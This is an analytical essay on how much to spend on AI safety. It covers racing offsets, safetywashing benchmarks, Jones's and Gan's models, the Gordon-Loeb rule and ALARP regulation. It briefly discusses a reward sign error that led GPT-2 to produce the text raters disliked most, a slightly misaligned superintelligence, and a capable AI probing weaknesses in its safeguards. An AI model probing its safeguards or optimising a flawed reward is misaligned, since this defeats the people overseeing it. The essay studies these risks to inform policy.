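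If safety research became 25% more productive and the laboratories kept the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the laboratories would speed up because the danger was lower, so the chance would fall only to 66%. For larger improvements, too, the faster race would cancel between 26% and 34% of the gain. Safety research is still worth doing because the offset is only partial. Under a common limit on the pace of research, the same progress would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 6%. These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. The 75%, for instance, is a judgement that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

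Competitors may also be wrong to think that racing is in their interest. Supporters of a race often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reply that this leaves out the risks racing creates for the winner, such as losing control of the system or provoking a preventive war. Suppose each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each country then does better by racing, whatever the other does. But if the added danger reduces the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2.5, a country does better by holding back as long as it expects the other to do the same. Reassurance and verification can then be enough to stop the race, which they could not do in a prisoner's dilemma.

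### Safetywashing

People can also react to a safety gain that never happened or was smaller than they believed. Suppose a developer believes a new method has halved the risk per use, and lets use grow by 80%. By the formula, total risk should fall by 10%. But if the method cut the risk per use by only 10%, total risk rises by 62%.

Tests of AI safety can mislead developers in this way if they mostly measure capability, meaning how well a model performs tasks in general. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses its title to mean presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. The researchers gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on its results in ordinary tests, such as mathematics and reasoning. They then calculated how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical,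 and −100% means it is reversed. The safety tests are scored so that higher always means safer.

| What the safety test measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Resisting attempts by users to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | −66.8% |
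| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety tests they examined were closely tied to capability. A company could improve its results in the first three rows just by training a larger model, but its results in the last two would probably get worse. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the same reason for treating safety tests differently from other tests. GPT-5 is far better than GPT-2 at most tasks, but it could also help with weapon design that GPT-2 could not attempt.

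The result can depend on the choice of measure. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, because it also improves when a model gets more answers right. A measure of calibration alone had a correlation of only 20.1%.

A property can be important even when the correlation is high. If larger models repeat fewer misconceptions, their users are better off. But the problem will probably shrink as models improve, so safety researchers can do more good elsewhere. A low correlation does not prove that a test is good, because a test that measured nothing would also have one.

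Safety scores can also mislead in other ways. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) examined models that plan physical actions, such as those of a robot. Across 18 open models, the rate of safe plans rose with model size, but only 0.45 times as fast as the ability to make workable plans. Most of the improvement in safety came from better planning, while awareness of danger hardly changed.

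*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared four safety tests for AI agents, using up to 22 models. In one test, a model judges whether records of an agent's behaviour are unsafe, and 52.7% of them are. A program that answers "unsafe" every time scores 0.69 on the test's main measure, higher than five of the 21 real models with valid results. The safest models also differed from test to test. Llama-3.1-8B did best of 18 models at not carrying out harmful tasks and worst at recognising harmless behaviour as harmless. A company could make this model look either very safe or very unsafe by choosing which result to publish.

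More capable models do not always get better safety scores. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models handle human-rights scenarios, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability, but its average score for avoiding harm was 0.09 lower.

### Near misses

Partial success could also be worse than failure. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, raises this possibility in *Astronomical suffering from slightly misaligned AI*. A superintelligence that did not care about people would have no reason to keep them alive, but one that had learned most human values and got an important part wrong might keep enormous numbers of people, or other beings that can suffer, in terrible conditions.

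A small accident at OpenAI shows how a nearly correct goal can go wrong. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes training a version of GPT-2 to write text that people would like. A coding error reversed the sign of the reward overnight. Because the reward accurately captured what people disliked, the model learned to write the sexually explicit text they had been told to rate lowest.

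Tomasik says near misses are possible but does not claim they are likely. A sceptic can reply that a near miss would require a very specific mistake, since the system must care enough about conscious beings to keep them in existence and still treat them horribly. There are no data for estimating the probability, but even a small one could matter. If a near miss were 100 times as bad as extinction, cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would do more harm than good if it raised the chance of a near miss by more than 0.01 percentage points.

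### Signs to watch for, and remedies

| Reaction | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| More use, or less careful use | Use grows by a factor of more than 1/(1 − a) | Limit total risk as well as risk per use |
| Earlier release | A safety result brings the launch date forward | Set the conditions for release before the results are in |
| Racing | Competitors shorten their testing after a safety advance | Agree on a common pace and verify it |
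| False assurance | Safety scores rise only when models get larger | Compare safety methods on the same model |
| Near miss | A small change to the goal produces the opposite behaviour | Make the system stop when its goal or reward looks wrong |

A developer can check for increased use with ordinary records. Suppose a developer makes its agent 30% less likely to cause an accident on each task. Total risk will rise if the agent's workload grows by more than about 43%. The developer should also record what the agent is allowed to do, because giving it access to bank accounts can increase the risk even if the number of tasks stays the same.

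A company can check whether safety work is speeding up a release by writing down its planned launch date and the largest risk it will accept before the work begins. If it later chooses an earlier date or raises the risk limit, outsiders can see that it has given up some of the safety gain for speed. The company should base the risk limit on harm to everyone.

A single company has much less control over a race. In Gan's scenario, if one of the three laboratories slows to the best common pace, the others slow down only a little, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This drop is 27% of what a rule binding all three would achieve. In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and outside audits. The accord is voluntary and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI, so Gan expects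 the race to continue at the same speed.

To guard against false assurance, Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a new safety test also report how closely its scores correlate with capability. A buyer or regulator can ask for the same model's results with and without the safety method, on several tests that the developer did not choose. If the improvement disappears on those tests, the company should withdraw any extra access it gave the system because of the old scores.

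## Deciding how much to spend

A developer who has allowed for people's reactions still has to decide how much to spend on safety. The standard answer in economics is to keep spending until another dollar would prevent only a dollar of expected loss, because any spending beyond that point costs more than the loss it prevents.

### The next billion

The earlier project starts with a 20% risk, of which two percentage points are irreducible. Suppose each billion dollars spent on safety removes a fifth of the remaining removable risk, and a catastrophe would cost $100 billion. Each percentage point of risk is then an expected loss of $1 billion.

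The first billion dollars lowers the risk by 3.6 percentage points and so prevents $3.6 billion of expected loss. The sixth prevents about $1.2 billion, but the seventh prevents only $0.94 billion, about $60 million less than it costs. The developer should therefore stop after six, with a risk of 6.7% remaining. Someone who looked only at the average return would spend too much, because $7 billion prevents $14.2 billion of expected loss in total.

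Now suppose that 12 points are irreducible instead of two, so the risk starts at 30%. Each billion removes the same amount of risk as before, so the developer should still spend six billion, even though a risk of 16.7% will remain. That remaining risk may be a good reason not to build the system, but if the developer is going ahead, it doesn't justify spending less on the part of the risk that effort can remove.

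The size of the removable risk matters. If the project starts with a 20% risk and only four percentage points are removable, even the first billion dollars spent prevents only $0.8 billion of loss, so this kind of safety work isn't worth buying. Irreducible risk also weakens the case for spending when it comes from a separate danger that will probably kill everyone anyway.

The rule assumes diminishing returns. If there is a threshold at $10 billion, a developer who judged each billion separately would never spend the first, even though spending the whole $10 billion would lower the risk by 18 points and prevent $18 billion of loss. Where there may be a threshold, the developer has to compare whole budgets.

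A company may also count only its own losses. If it could pay at most $20 billion of the $100 billion in damage, the first billion spent on safety would save it only $0.72 billion, so it would spend nothing. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives further reasons to expect AI companies to underspend on safety: the research has high upfront costs, competitors get some of the benefits, and the race for market share diverts money to other uses. Trout works for an AI insurance underwriter, which has an interest in the insurance mandate he proposes, but these reasons don't depend on insurance being the remedy.

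### Jones's model

Economists can't price extinction by the cost of repairing the damage, so they need another method. American regulators price small reductions in the chance of death using the value of a statistical life, which is about $10 million. At that price, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person, about $85,000.

Jones uses this value to work out how much society should spend on reducing extinction risk from AI, assuming that someone will build it. He compares the problem with Covid-19, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and gave up nearly 4% of GDP, though he grants that nobody has shown 4% was the right amount.

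In his model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for a period of ten years. Extinction, if it comes, comes once, at the end of the period. The risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ<sub>0</sub> + φδ<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−αNx</sup>

where

- x is what each person spends on safety, and N is the number of people, so Nx is the total
- δ(x) is the risk of extinction after that spending
- δ<sub>0</sub> is the risk if nobody spends anything
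- φ is the fraction of the risk that money could remove, which makes (1 − φ)δ<sub>0</sub> the irreducible risk
- α determines how quickly money removes the rest.

People choose x to make u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV as large as possible. Here c is consumption, u(c) is the utility it brings, V is the value of the life they will have if they survive, and β discounts that value because it lies in the future. At the best level of spending,

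u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV

Economists call this the first-order condition. It is the marginal rule with utility in place of money. The left side is the utility people lose by consuming one unit less. The right side is the reduction in risk from spending that unit on safety, multiplied by the value of the future at stake. The irreducible risk is a constant, so it drops out of δ′(x). Optimal spending in the model is therefore the same whether half of a 1% risk or a tenth of a 5% risk can be removed.

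In the baseline, the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending one year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. The table shows how his answer changes when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Best yearly spending, share of GDP | Risk left |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
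| The risk starts at 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Four-fifths of the risk is removable | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| People also value a future generation as large as today's | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Spending falls if money becomes much less effective at reducing the risk, because each dollar then buys too little safety. It also falls if money becomes much more effective, because a smaller sum then buys most of the safety available.

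Society should spend nothing if even the first dollar costs more than it is worth, which happens when u′(c) is larger than −δ′(x)βV at zero spending. Jones simplifies this to

ξ × T × WTP < 1

where ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years in the period, and WTP is what people would pay to be rid of all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline this comes to 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, so spending is worthwhile. It would drop below 1 if the starting risk were 0.1%, or if money were five times less effective.

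Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations. He drew the starting risk from between zero and 2%, the removable fraction from between zero and 100%, and the effectiveness of money from an almost equally wide range. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%.

### A problem with the 15.8%

The baseline answer in the March 2025 version of the paper is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which is more than the benefit could be worth. Only half of the 1% risk is removable. At $10 million a life, removing all of that half would be worth $50,000 to each person, or about 60% of one year's GDP per person. The spending adds up to 158% of a year's GDP, more than two and a half times that benefit, and would not remove all of the removable risk.

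The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The value of life enters the calculation as a number of years of consumption, while spending enters as a share of a decade's income. This overstates the value of life relative to spending by a factor of ten. The same factor appears as T in the condition for spending nothing. Without it, the baseline gives 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of a danger whose full removal people value at 0.6 of a year's GDP, so they should not spend it.

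With matching units, the best spending in the baseline is zero, and it stays at zero until the starting risk reaches about 2.4%. In most of the simulations, the best spending would also be zero. But the published figures still hold for risks ten times as large. If the chance of extinction is 10% and half of it is removable, the best spending is 15.8% of GDP a year, which leaves a risk of 6.7%. If the chance is 5%, the best spending is 8.3% of GDP a year.

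Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the existential risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Those estimates are high enough to support his conclusion that society should spend several per cent of GDP on reducing the risk. Growiec and Prettner, using a different model, put the appropriate spending at 10% of consumption or more. If the risk is 1%, however, the interests of people alive today don't justify spending several per cent of GDP unless the spending reduces risk more efficiently than Jones assumes.

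### How well money buys safety

The assumption that spending a year's GDP would halve the removable risk is not based on data. A year's GDP in the United States is about $29 trillion, far more than anyone has spent on AI safety. The estimated effect of even the first dollar follows from this assumption and the exponential curve. If $29 trillion halves the removable risk, the first billion removes about 0.0024% of it. At a starting risk of 1%, that billion prevents about $0.4 billion of expected loss.

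Suppose instead that $29 trillion would still halve the removable risk, but that returns are logarithmic, as Cotton-Barratt proposed for research. Each doubling of spending then removes an equal share of the risk, and there are about 15 doublings between $1 billion and $29 trillion. The first billion removes about 3.4% of the removable risk, some 1,400 times as much as on the exponential curve. By the marginal rule, the country should spend about $830 billion in total, or roughly 0.3% of GDP a year for a decade. Under the exponential curve it should spend nothing, even though both calculations assume the same risk and the same effect from spending $29 trillion.

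A government deciding whether to spend another billion dollars doesn't need to know which curve is right over the whole range. If it counts only the 340 million people in the United States and values each life at $10 million, the billion is worth spending as long as it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about three in ten million. That is a small reduction, but nobody can measure whether a research programme achieves it.

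Some evidence suggests that small sums can achieve a lot on well-defined problems. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment from April 2026 in which nine AI agents worked on a safety research problem for a total of 800 hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000. The agents closed 97% of the targeted performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. This makes large gains from early effort more plausible, at least for problems with a score to improve. Whether the same is true of reducing extinction risk depends on how far such progress carries over to much more capable systems.

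### Dividing a laboratory's computing power

An AI laboratory's scarcest resource is often computing power, or compute, rather than money. Chips that run safety experiments can't serve customers or train a stronger model at the same time. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan asks which of these uses a laboratory should cut back.

The laboratory in the model starts with 50% of its compute in capability research (making AI more powerful), 5% in safety research and 45% in serving customers. As in Gan's model of a race, development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of control over AI. A regulator wants to minimize that chance within two limits. Customers may lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months, and no new capability may arrive more than a year late.

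| Compute for safety research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout, with the increase taken from customers | 57.7% |
| More than a third at first, falling to 5% halfway through, with the increase taken from customers | 51.0% |

Customers lose the same amount under the last two plans. Starting early works better because safety knowledge protects against every later danger, so knowledge gained in the first months is useful for the longest. Customers also lose less for each chip taken from them early, because the models are weaker then. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the early plan lowers it to about 14%.

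Taking the compute from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but it also postpones the day when the laboratory finishes and can hand its research chips to customers. If customers could use most of those chips straight away, the delay would deprive them of a lot of compute, so the compute for safety should come from the customers' share. Otherwise, some should come from capability research too. With the 11.5% limit, allowing cuts to capability research lowers the risk under the best plans by less than one further percentage point.

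The answer also depends on how large the research share already is. Gan calculates that when it is above about 64%, slowing capability research is the cheaper way to fund safety, however much compute customers could use later. Anthropic's filing to go public implies that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. Gan concludes from this that extra safety compute should come from capability research. But the 73% includes free users and the company's own everyday use, so the research share could be below 64%.

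Each further sacrifice removes less additional risk. When only customers bear the sacrifice and the timing is right, giving up 11.5% of services removes 24 percentage points of risk. Going from 11.5% to 34.5% removes another 15 points, and doubling the sacrifice to 69.1% removes only six more. Because the model has no prices, it can't show how much to sacrifice, but it does show how to get the most safety from an amount that someone else has chosen.

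Gan calls the results conditional because they depend on the AI Futures Project's judgements about risk, including the productivity of safety research as well as the 75% risk at full speed. Gan sets that productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk to 40%. The productivity of safety work matters as much here as it does in Jones's model. In the baseline, a steady safety share of 14.5% lowers the risk from 75% to 58%. If safety research were only a quarter as productive and the underlying dangers stayed the same, the risk at full speed would be 97.9%, and the same share would lower it only to 96.8%.

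### Fixed shares and actual spending

Most public proposals give a share without these calculations. Gan mentions two. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, spread over four years.

OpenAI's pledge did not last in its original form. The company dissolved the team in charge of the work in May 2024, after both of its leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. The pledge also covered a fixed amount of compute, so its share of the total could shrink as the company grew quickly. If a company's compute doubles every year, 20% of what it had in 2023 is 2.5% of what it has in 2026.

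AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, suggests legal minimums for the share of compute that American companies devote to serving outside customers and to safety research. For example, minimums of 70% for customers and 25% for safety would leave 5% for making models more powerful. To stop companies from passing off capability research as safety research, the proposal requires them to publish the code and results from their safety compute, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute to improve its models would then pay for the research but share the benefit with its competitors. But companies might keep their most advanced methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them. The group therefore suggests starting the safety minimum at around 5% and raising it once the rules work.

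It is hard to find out what share of their compute laboratories actually use for safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes that laboratories report how they divide their compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its research compute between 13 and 20 July. Gan notes that this estimate relied on staff labelling a single week's work as best they could.

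| Source of the figure | Share for safety | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues' call, 2024 | At least a third | AI research budgets |
| OpenAI's pledge, 2023 | 20% over four years | Compute secured by July 2023 |
| AI Futures Project's example, 2026 | 25%, starting near 5% | All of a company's compute |
| Anthropic's estimate, July 2026 | About 6% | Compute for AI research |

Anthropic's share is less than a fifth of what Bengio and colleagues asked for, if compute is a fair guide to the whole budget. It is lower than 6% as a share of all the company's compute. That is still a lot of money. Gan reports that Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, so if the 6% held for the whole quarter, safety research accounted for at most about $330 million of that, not counting salaries.

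Publications are a weaker guide. *how much of ai labs research is safety*, a LessWrong post from January 2026, finds that safety work makes up a falling share of Anthropic's publications. The author warns that the count treats every publication as equal, regardless of how much work went into it.

Spending a fixed share of the research budget on safety ignores how much loss the next dollar would prevent. In the example with a $100 billion catastrophe, the right safety budget is about $6 billion whatever the size of the company. Under a one-third rule, a company with a $6 billion research budget would spend $2 billion on safety, even though another $1 billion would prevent $2.3 billion of loss. A company with a $60 billion research budget would spend $20 billion, and the last billion would prevent only about $50 million of loss. If a larger research budget also produces a more dangerous system,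 the right amount grows with the budget, but it would stay at a third only by coincidence.

Another weakness of a constant safety share is its timing. In Gan's scenario, it leaves the risk almost seven points higher than a share that starts high, for the same cost to customers. The AI Futures Project also criticises constant shares, but for nearly the opposite reason. It says they slow development mostly in the early stages, when the danger is lower, whereas extra time is worth more later, when AI systems are good enough to help with safety research. Gan's baseline assumes that safety research stays equally productive throughout. Safety's share would rise over time relative to customers' only if that productivity more than tripled by the end of the 18 months. An increase that large is quite possible, since AI agents already outdo human researchers on some safety problems.

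The great advantage of fixed shares is that an auditor can check them without estimating the risk of extinction. In Gan's simulations, choosing a constant share before knowing how productive safety research will be usually adds less than 0.3 percentage points of risk compared with choosing it afterwards. The increase is around five to eight points if safety research also makes models more powerful.

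Some proposals try to tie effort more closely to danger. IFP, a think tank in Washington, suggests moving resources towards safety or wider use of AI only when automated AI research crosses a threshold for severe risk. The AI Futures Project would ideally have outside assessors estimate each company's risk and hold it below a monthly limit. Each company could then choose the cheapest way to lower its risk, such as closer monitoring or a safer design. This comes closer to the marginal rule, but it depends on assessors who can estimate the risk well and resist pressure from the companies. Until such assessors exist, a minimum share is a reasonable floor, as long as people don't treat it as the right amount.

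### The 37% rule from information security

In 2002, Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb derived a well-known upper limit on how much a company should invest to protect a set of data. As *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) explains, the expected loss is the chance of an attack, times the chance that it succeeds, times the damage it would do. Investment lowers the chance that an attack succeeds. For the two families of curves that Gordon and Loeb used to relate investment to that chance, the best investment is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the original expected loss.

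The exponential curve shows where this number comes from. Suppose the expected loss is M, and spending z reduces it to Me<sup>−kz</sup>.

1. The total cost is z + Me<sup>−kz</sup>, which is lowest when kMe<sup>−kz</sup> = 1.
2. Solving for z gives z = ln(kM)/k.
3. As a share of the expected loss, this is ln(kM)/(kM).
4. The function ln(u)/u is largest when u = e, where it equals 1/e.

With an expected loss of $10 million, the company should therefore never spend more than about $3.7 million, and it should often spend less. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) shows that when a system is already fairly secure, further investment may not be worthwhile. If the company cannot remove some of the loss, the limit is 37% of the part it can remove.

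The 37% limit does not hold for every curve, and Jan Willemson constructed exceptions to it in 2006. *SECAdvisor* (2023) traces the limit to a property called log-convexity, which means that each further dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining loss than the dollar before. A straight line breaks this condition. If every million dollars removes $1.1 million of a $10 million expected loss until none is left, the company should spend $9.1 million, or 91% of the expected loss. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) credits Yuliy Baryshnikov with a fully general proof of the rule, but the straight-line example shows that the proof must assume some such condition.

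*Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) points out that the rule also assumes the company buys the best protection available for its money. Another assumption is that attackers don't adapt. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who decides rationally how much to invest in an attack. The defender may then do best to spend as much as the whole potential loss, which is more than the expected loss, let alone 37% of it.

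The rule is a sensible starting point for ordinary AI failures. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply it to controls on what AI agents may do. A company can estimate what it would lose if an agent leaked its customers' records. Gordon and colleagues later extended the model to include harm to other people, which raises the spending limit by up to 37% of that expected harm.

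The rule is less suited to extinction risks because it treats every dollar as equally valuable, no matter how much people have already spent. At $10 million a life, a 1% risk to everyone in the United States is an expected loss of $34 trillion, and 37% of that is about $12.6 trillion, or 4.4% of GDP a year for a decade, which the country could afford. With a 10% risk, the limit would be $126 trillion, more than four years of GDP. Long before people had spent that much, they would be short of food and medicine, and another dollar of consumption would be worth far more to them than the first one they gave up. Jones's model accounts for this by measuring the cost in utility. Counting future generations as well makes the expected loss so large that 37% of it no longer limits spending.

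The other conditions are doubtful too. A capable AI system that looked for weaknesses in its safeguards would behave more like the rational attacker than a fixed threat. And if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that safety work achieves little until people understand AI well enough, the effort curve has a threshold. The best budget could then be nothing or nearly the whole expected loss, and a society that stopped at 37% might spend an enormous sum and be no safer.

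## Deciding whether to accept the risk that remains

In the earlier example, a developer who follows the marginal rule spends $6 billion on safety and stops with a 6.7% chance of a $100 billion catastrophe. The rule doesn't show that anyone should run that risk.

Whether a developer has done enough to reduce a risk is a different question from whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead. A chemical plant can have every sensible safeguard and still be too dangerous to run next to a school. A lift that rarely hurts anyone can still lack a cheap part that would make it safer. Regulators of older hazards have had to answer both questions, and the simplest answer they tried was to allow no risk at all.

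### Zero-risk rules in the United States

In 1958 Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which forbids regulators from approving a food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, however small the dose. The clause also covered pesticide residues that became more concentrated during food processing. For residues on raw food, the Environmental Protection Agency could weigh the risks against the benefits.

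This zero-risk rule protected people less than a rule that allowed a little risk would have. The National Research Council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987) estimated that allowing no residue in processed food, and also withdrawing approval for the raw crop, would cut the cancer risk from 28 pesticides by 55%. Limiting the risk from each pesticide on each crop to one in a million, in raw and processed food combined, would cut the total risk by 98% and revoke only 32% of the approvals.

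The zero-risk rule did worse because it didn't cover foods with no processed form, such as milk, meat and many fruits, which accounted for about 45% of the risk. Extending it to all food would have removed the whole risk, but it would have meant withdrawing every approval for these pesticides. The council also found that banning fungicides one at a time could increase the cancer risk if farmers switched to a more dangerous one that was still legal. Its estimates were very uncertain, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

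Another problem, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation*, was that the rule became stricter as instruments improved, even if the food stayed the same. Laboratories had learned to detect residues of a few parts per trillion. A law that banned any AI system with a known failure would similarly penalize the developers who tested most thoroughly, because they would find the most failures, and it would give their rivals a reason not to look for any.

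In 1996 Congress exempted pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause and required "a reasonable certainty of no harm" instead. For residues that cause cancer, a House committee expected the EPA to keep its existing interpretation, an added lifetime risk of at most one in a million. According to EPA's *Highlights of the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996*, the agency must also count exposure from drinking water and from other pesticides that do harm in the same way. A limit on AI risk would similarly need to cover all companies' releases together, as Häggström argues.

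The clause still applies to other additives. In January 2025 the FDA (2025), which regulates food and drugs, withdrew its approval of the dye Red No. 3 because high doses had caused cancer in male rats. The clause required the withdrawal, although the agency explained that the dye causes cancer through a hormonal mechanism specific to rats and that the available evidence does not support claims of a danger to people.

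The U.S. Supreme Court rejected a zero-risk policy for workplaces in the Benzene case of 1980. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) assumed that no exposure to a cancer-causing substance was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and set limits as low as industry could manage. On that basis it cut the limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia at high doses, from ten parts per million of air to one. Five of the nine justices struck down the new limit, four of them reasoning that "safe" does not mean "risk-free" and that OSHA had to find a significant risk before lowering the limit.

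The justices' two examples are far apart. They thought a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly insignificant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour could well be significant. According to industry testimony, the old benzene limit would lead to at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. That is one in 90,000 a year, or one in 2,000 over a 45-year career, which is half the justices' higher figure. OSHA had never decided whether a risk of that size was significant. In 1987, after estimating the risk, it again adopted a limit of one part per million.

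Three of the justices also placed on OSHA the burden of proving that a significant risk was more likely than not. They allowed the agency to make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported those assumptions. Placing the same burden on an AI regulator would favour developers who had collected little evidence about their own systems. If a failure could be irreversible, it is safer to require the developer to show that the risk is low.

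### What British law means by "reasonably practicable"

British law puts the burden on whoever creates the risk. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal had to decide whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. It held that an owner can refuse a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it requires are in "gross disproportion" to the risk it would avert. This is the basis of ALARP, the rule that a risk must be as low as reasonably practicable.

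The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces ALARP, calls the highest acceptable ratio of cost to benefit the proportion factor. This factor is always 1 under the marginal rule, but under ALARP it is higher and rises with the size of the risk. HSE has no formula for it, but in its guidance it mentions rules of thumb from the nuclear industry: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

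HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through the case of a chemical plant that might explode:

1. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year. Over the plant's 25-year life, that is about 1 in 4,000.
2. An explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. At £1,336,800 for each death and smaller sums for the injuries, the loss would be about £37.1 million.
3. The expected loss is £37.1 million divided by 4,000, or about £9,300.
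4. With a factor of 10, which HSE treats as a likely maximum here, the company might have to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate the risk.

The company would therefore have to install a £50,000 device that removed the danger, even though it would cost more than five times what it saved, but could refuse one that cost £200,000.

Several of HSE's other rules would be awkward for AI companies. A company can't do less because it is short of money. If two sets of precautions both pass the test, the company must choose the safer one, even if the other is much cheaper. A practice that everyone in an industry follows may still not be good enough, so a company can't defend a missing safeguard by pointing out that its rivals don't have it either.

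Under ALARP with a factor of 10, the AI developer facing a possible $100 billion catastrophe would have to keep spending until another billion dollars prevented less than $0.1 billion of expected loss. It would reach that point after spending $17 billion, almost three times as much as under the marginal rule. The remaining risk would then be about 2.4%, of which two percentage points are irreducible.

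### When the risk is too high at any price

ALARP alone would allow the developer to go ahead with that 2.4% risk. HSE therefore combines it with limits on the risk itself. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* divides risks into three regions. In the top region, a risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. In the middle region, people can tolerate the risk for the benefits, provided it is ALARP. In the bottom region, the risk is broadly acceptable, and HSE would not usually ask for further precautions unless they are reasonably practicable.

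The highest tolerable risk of death for a worker is 1 in 1,000 a year. The limit for a member of the public is stricter, at 1 in 10,000 a year, because someone else has imposed the risk. For both groups, a risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable. The risk of an accident at a major industrial site killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

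HSE based the disaster limit on a political judgement about one place, Canvey Island on the Thames, which had several dangerous industrial sites near people's homes. After improvements there and a discussion in Parliament, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. The nuclear industry prompted the whole approach, and HSE published the first version in February 1988 after Sir Frank Layfield, who had led a public inquiry into a planned nuclear power station, recommended it.

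HSE admits that the individual limits "rarely bite". Even in construction, the chance of a fatal accident in 1999–2000 was about 1 in 21,000 a year, far below the limit for workers. But in the rare cases where the limits matter, they can be essential. Suppose the chemical plant had a 1 in 500 chance of exploding each year, and an explosion was certain to kill some workers. Those workers' risk would be twice the upper limit. The expected loss over 25 years would be about £1.9 million, so with a factor of 10 the company could refuse any precaution that cost more than £19 million. If the only remaining precaution cost £30 million, the company could carry on without it under the comparison of costs, but not under the limit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major accident hazards, requires companies to reduce intolerable risks "almost irrespective of cost".

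The AI project fails in the same way. At $10 million a life, a $100 billion catastrophe is equivalent to 10,000 deaths. A 2.4% risk spread over ten years is 0.24% a year, which is 12 times HSE's limit for an accident that kills only 50. More spending on safety could not bring the risk within the limit, because the irreducible part alone is ten times the limit. The irreducible risk did not affect how much the developer should spend on safety, but it determines whether the developer should build the system at all.

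### Where ALARP strains for AI

The chemical company could estimate how often its plant would explode, but nobody can make a comparable estimate for an AI catastrophe. Informed people put its probability anywhere from almost zero to almost certain. HSE warns that if a company's figures could be wrong by a factor of three, a precaution that fails the cost test by a smaller factor may still be reasonably practicable. If the figures could be wrong by a factor of a thousand, the calculation can support almost any decision. For very uncertain risks, HSE advises paying more attention to how bad the consequences could be than to how likely they are.

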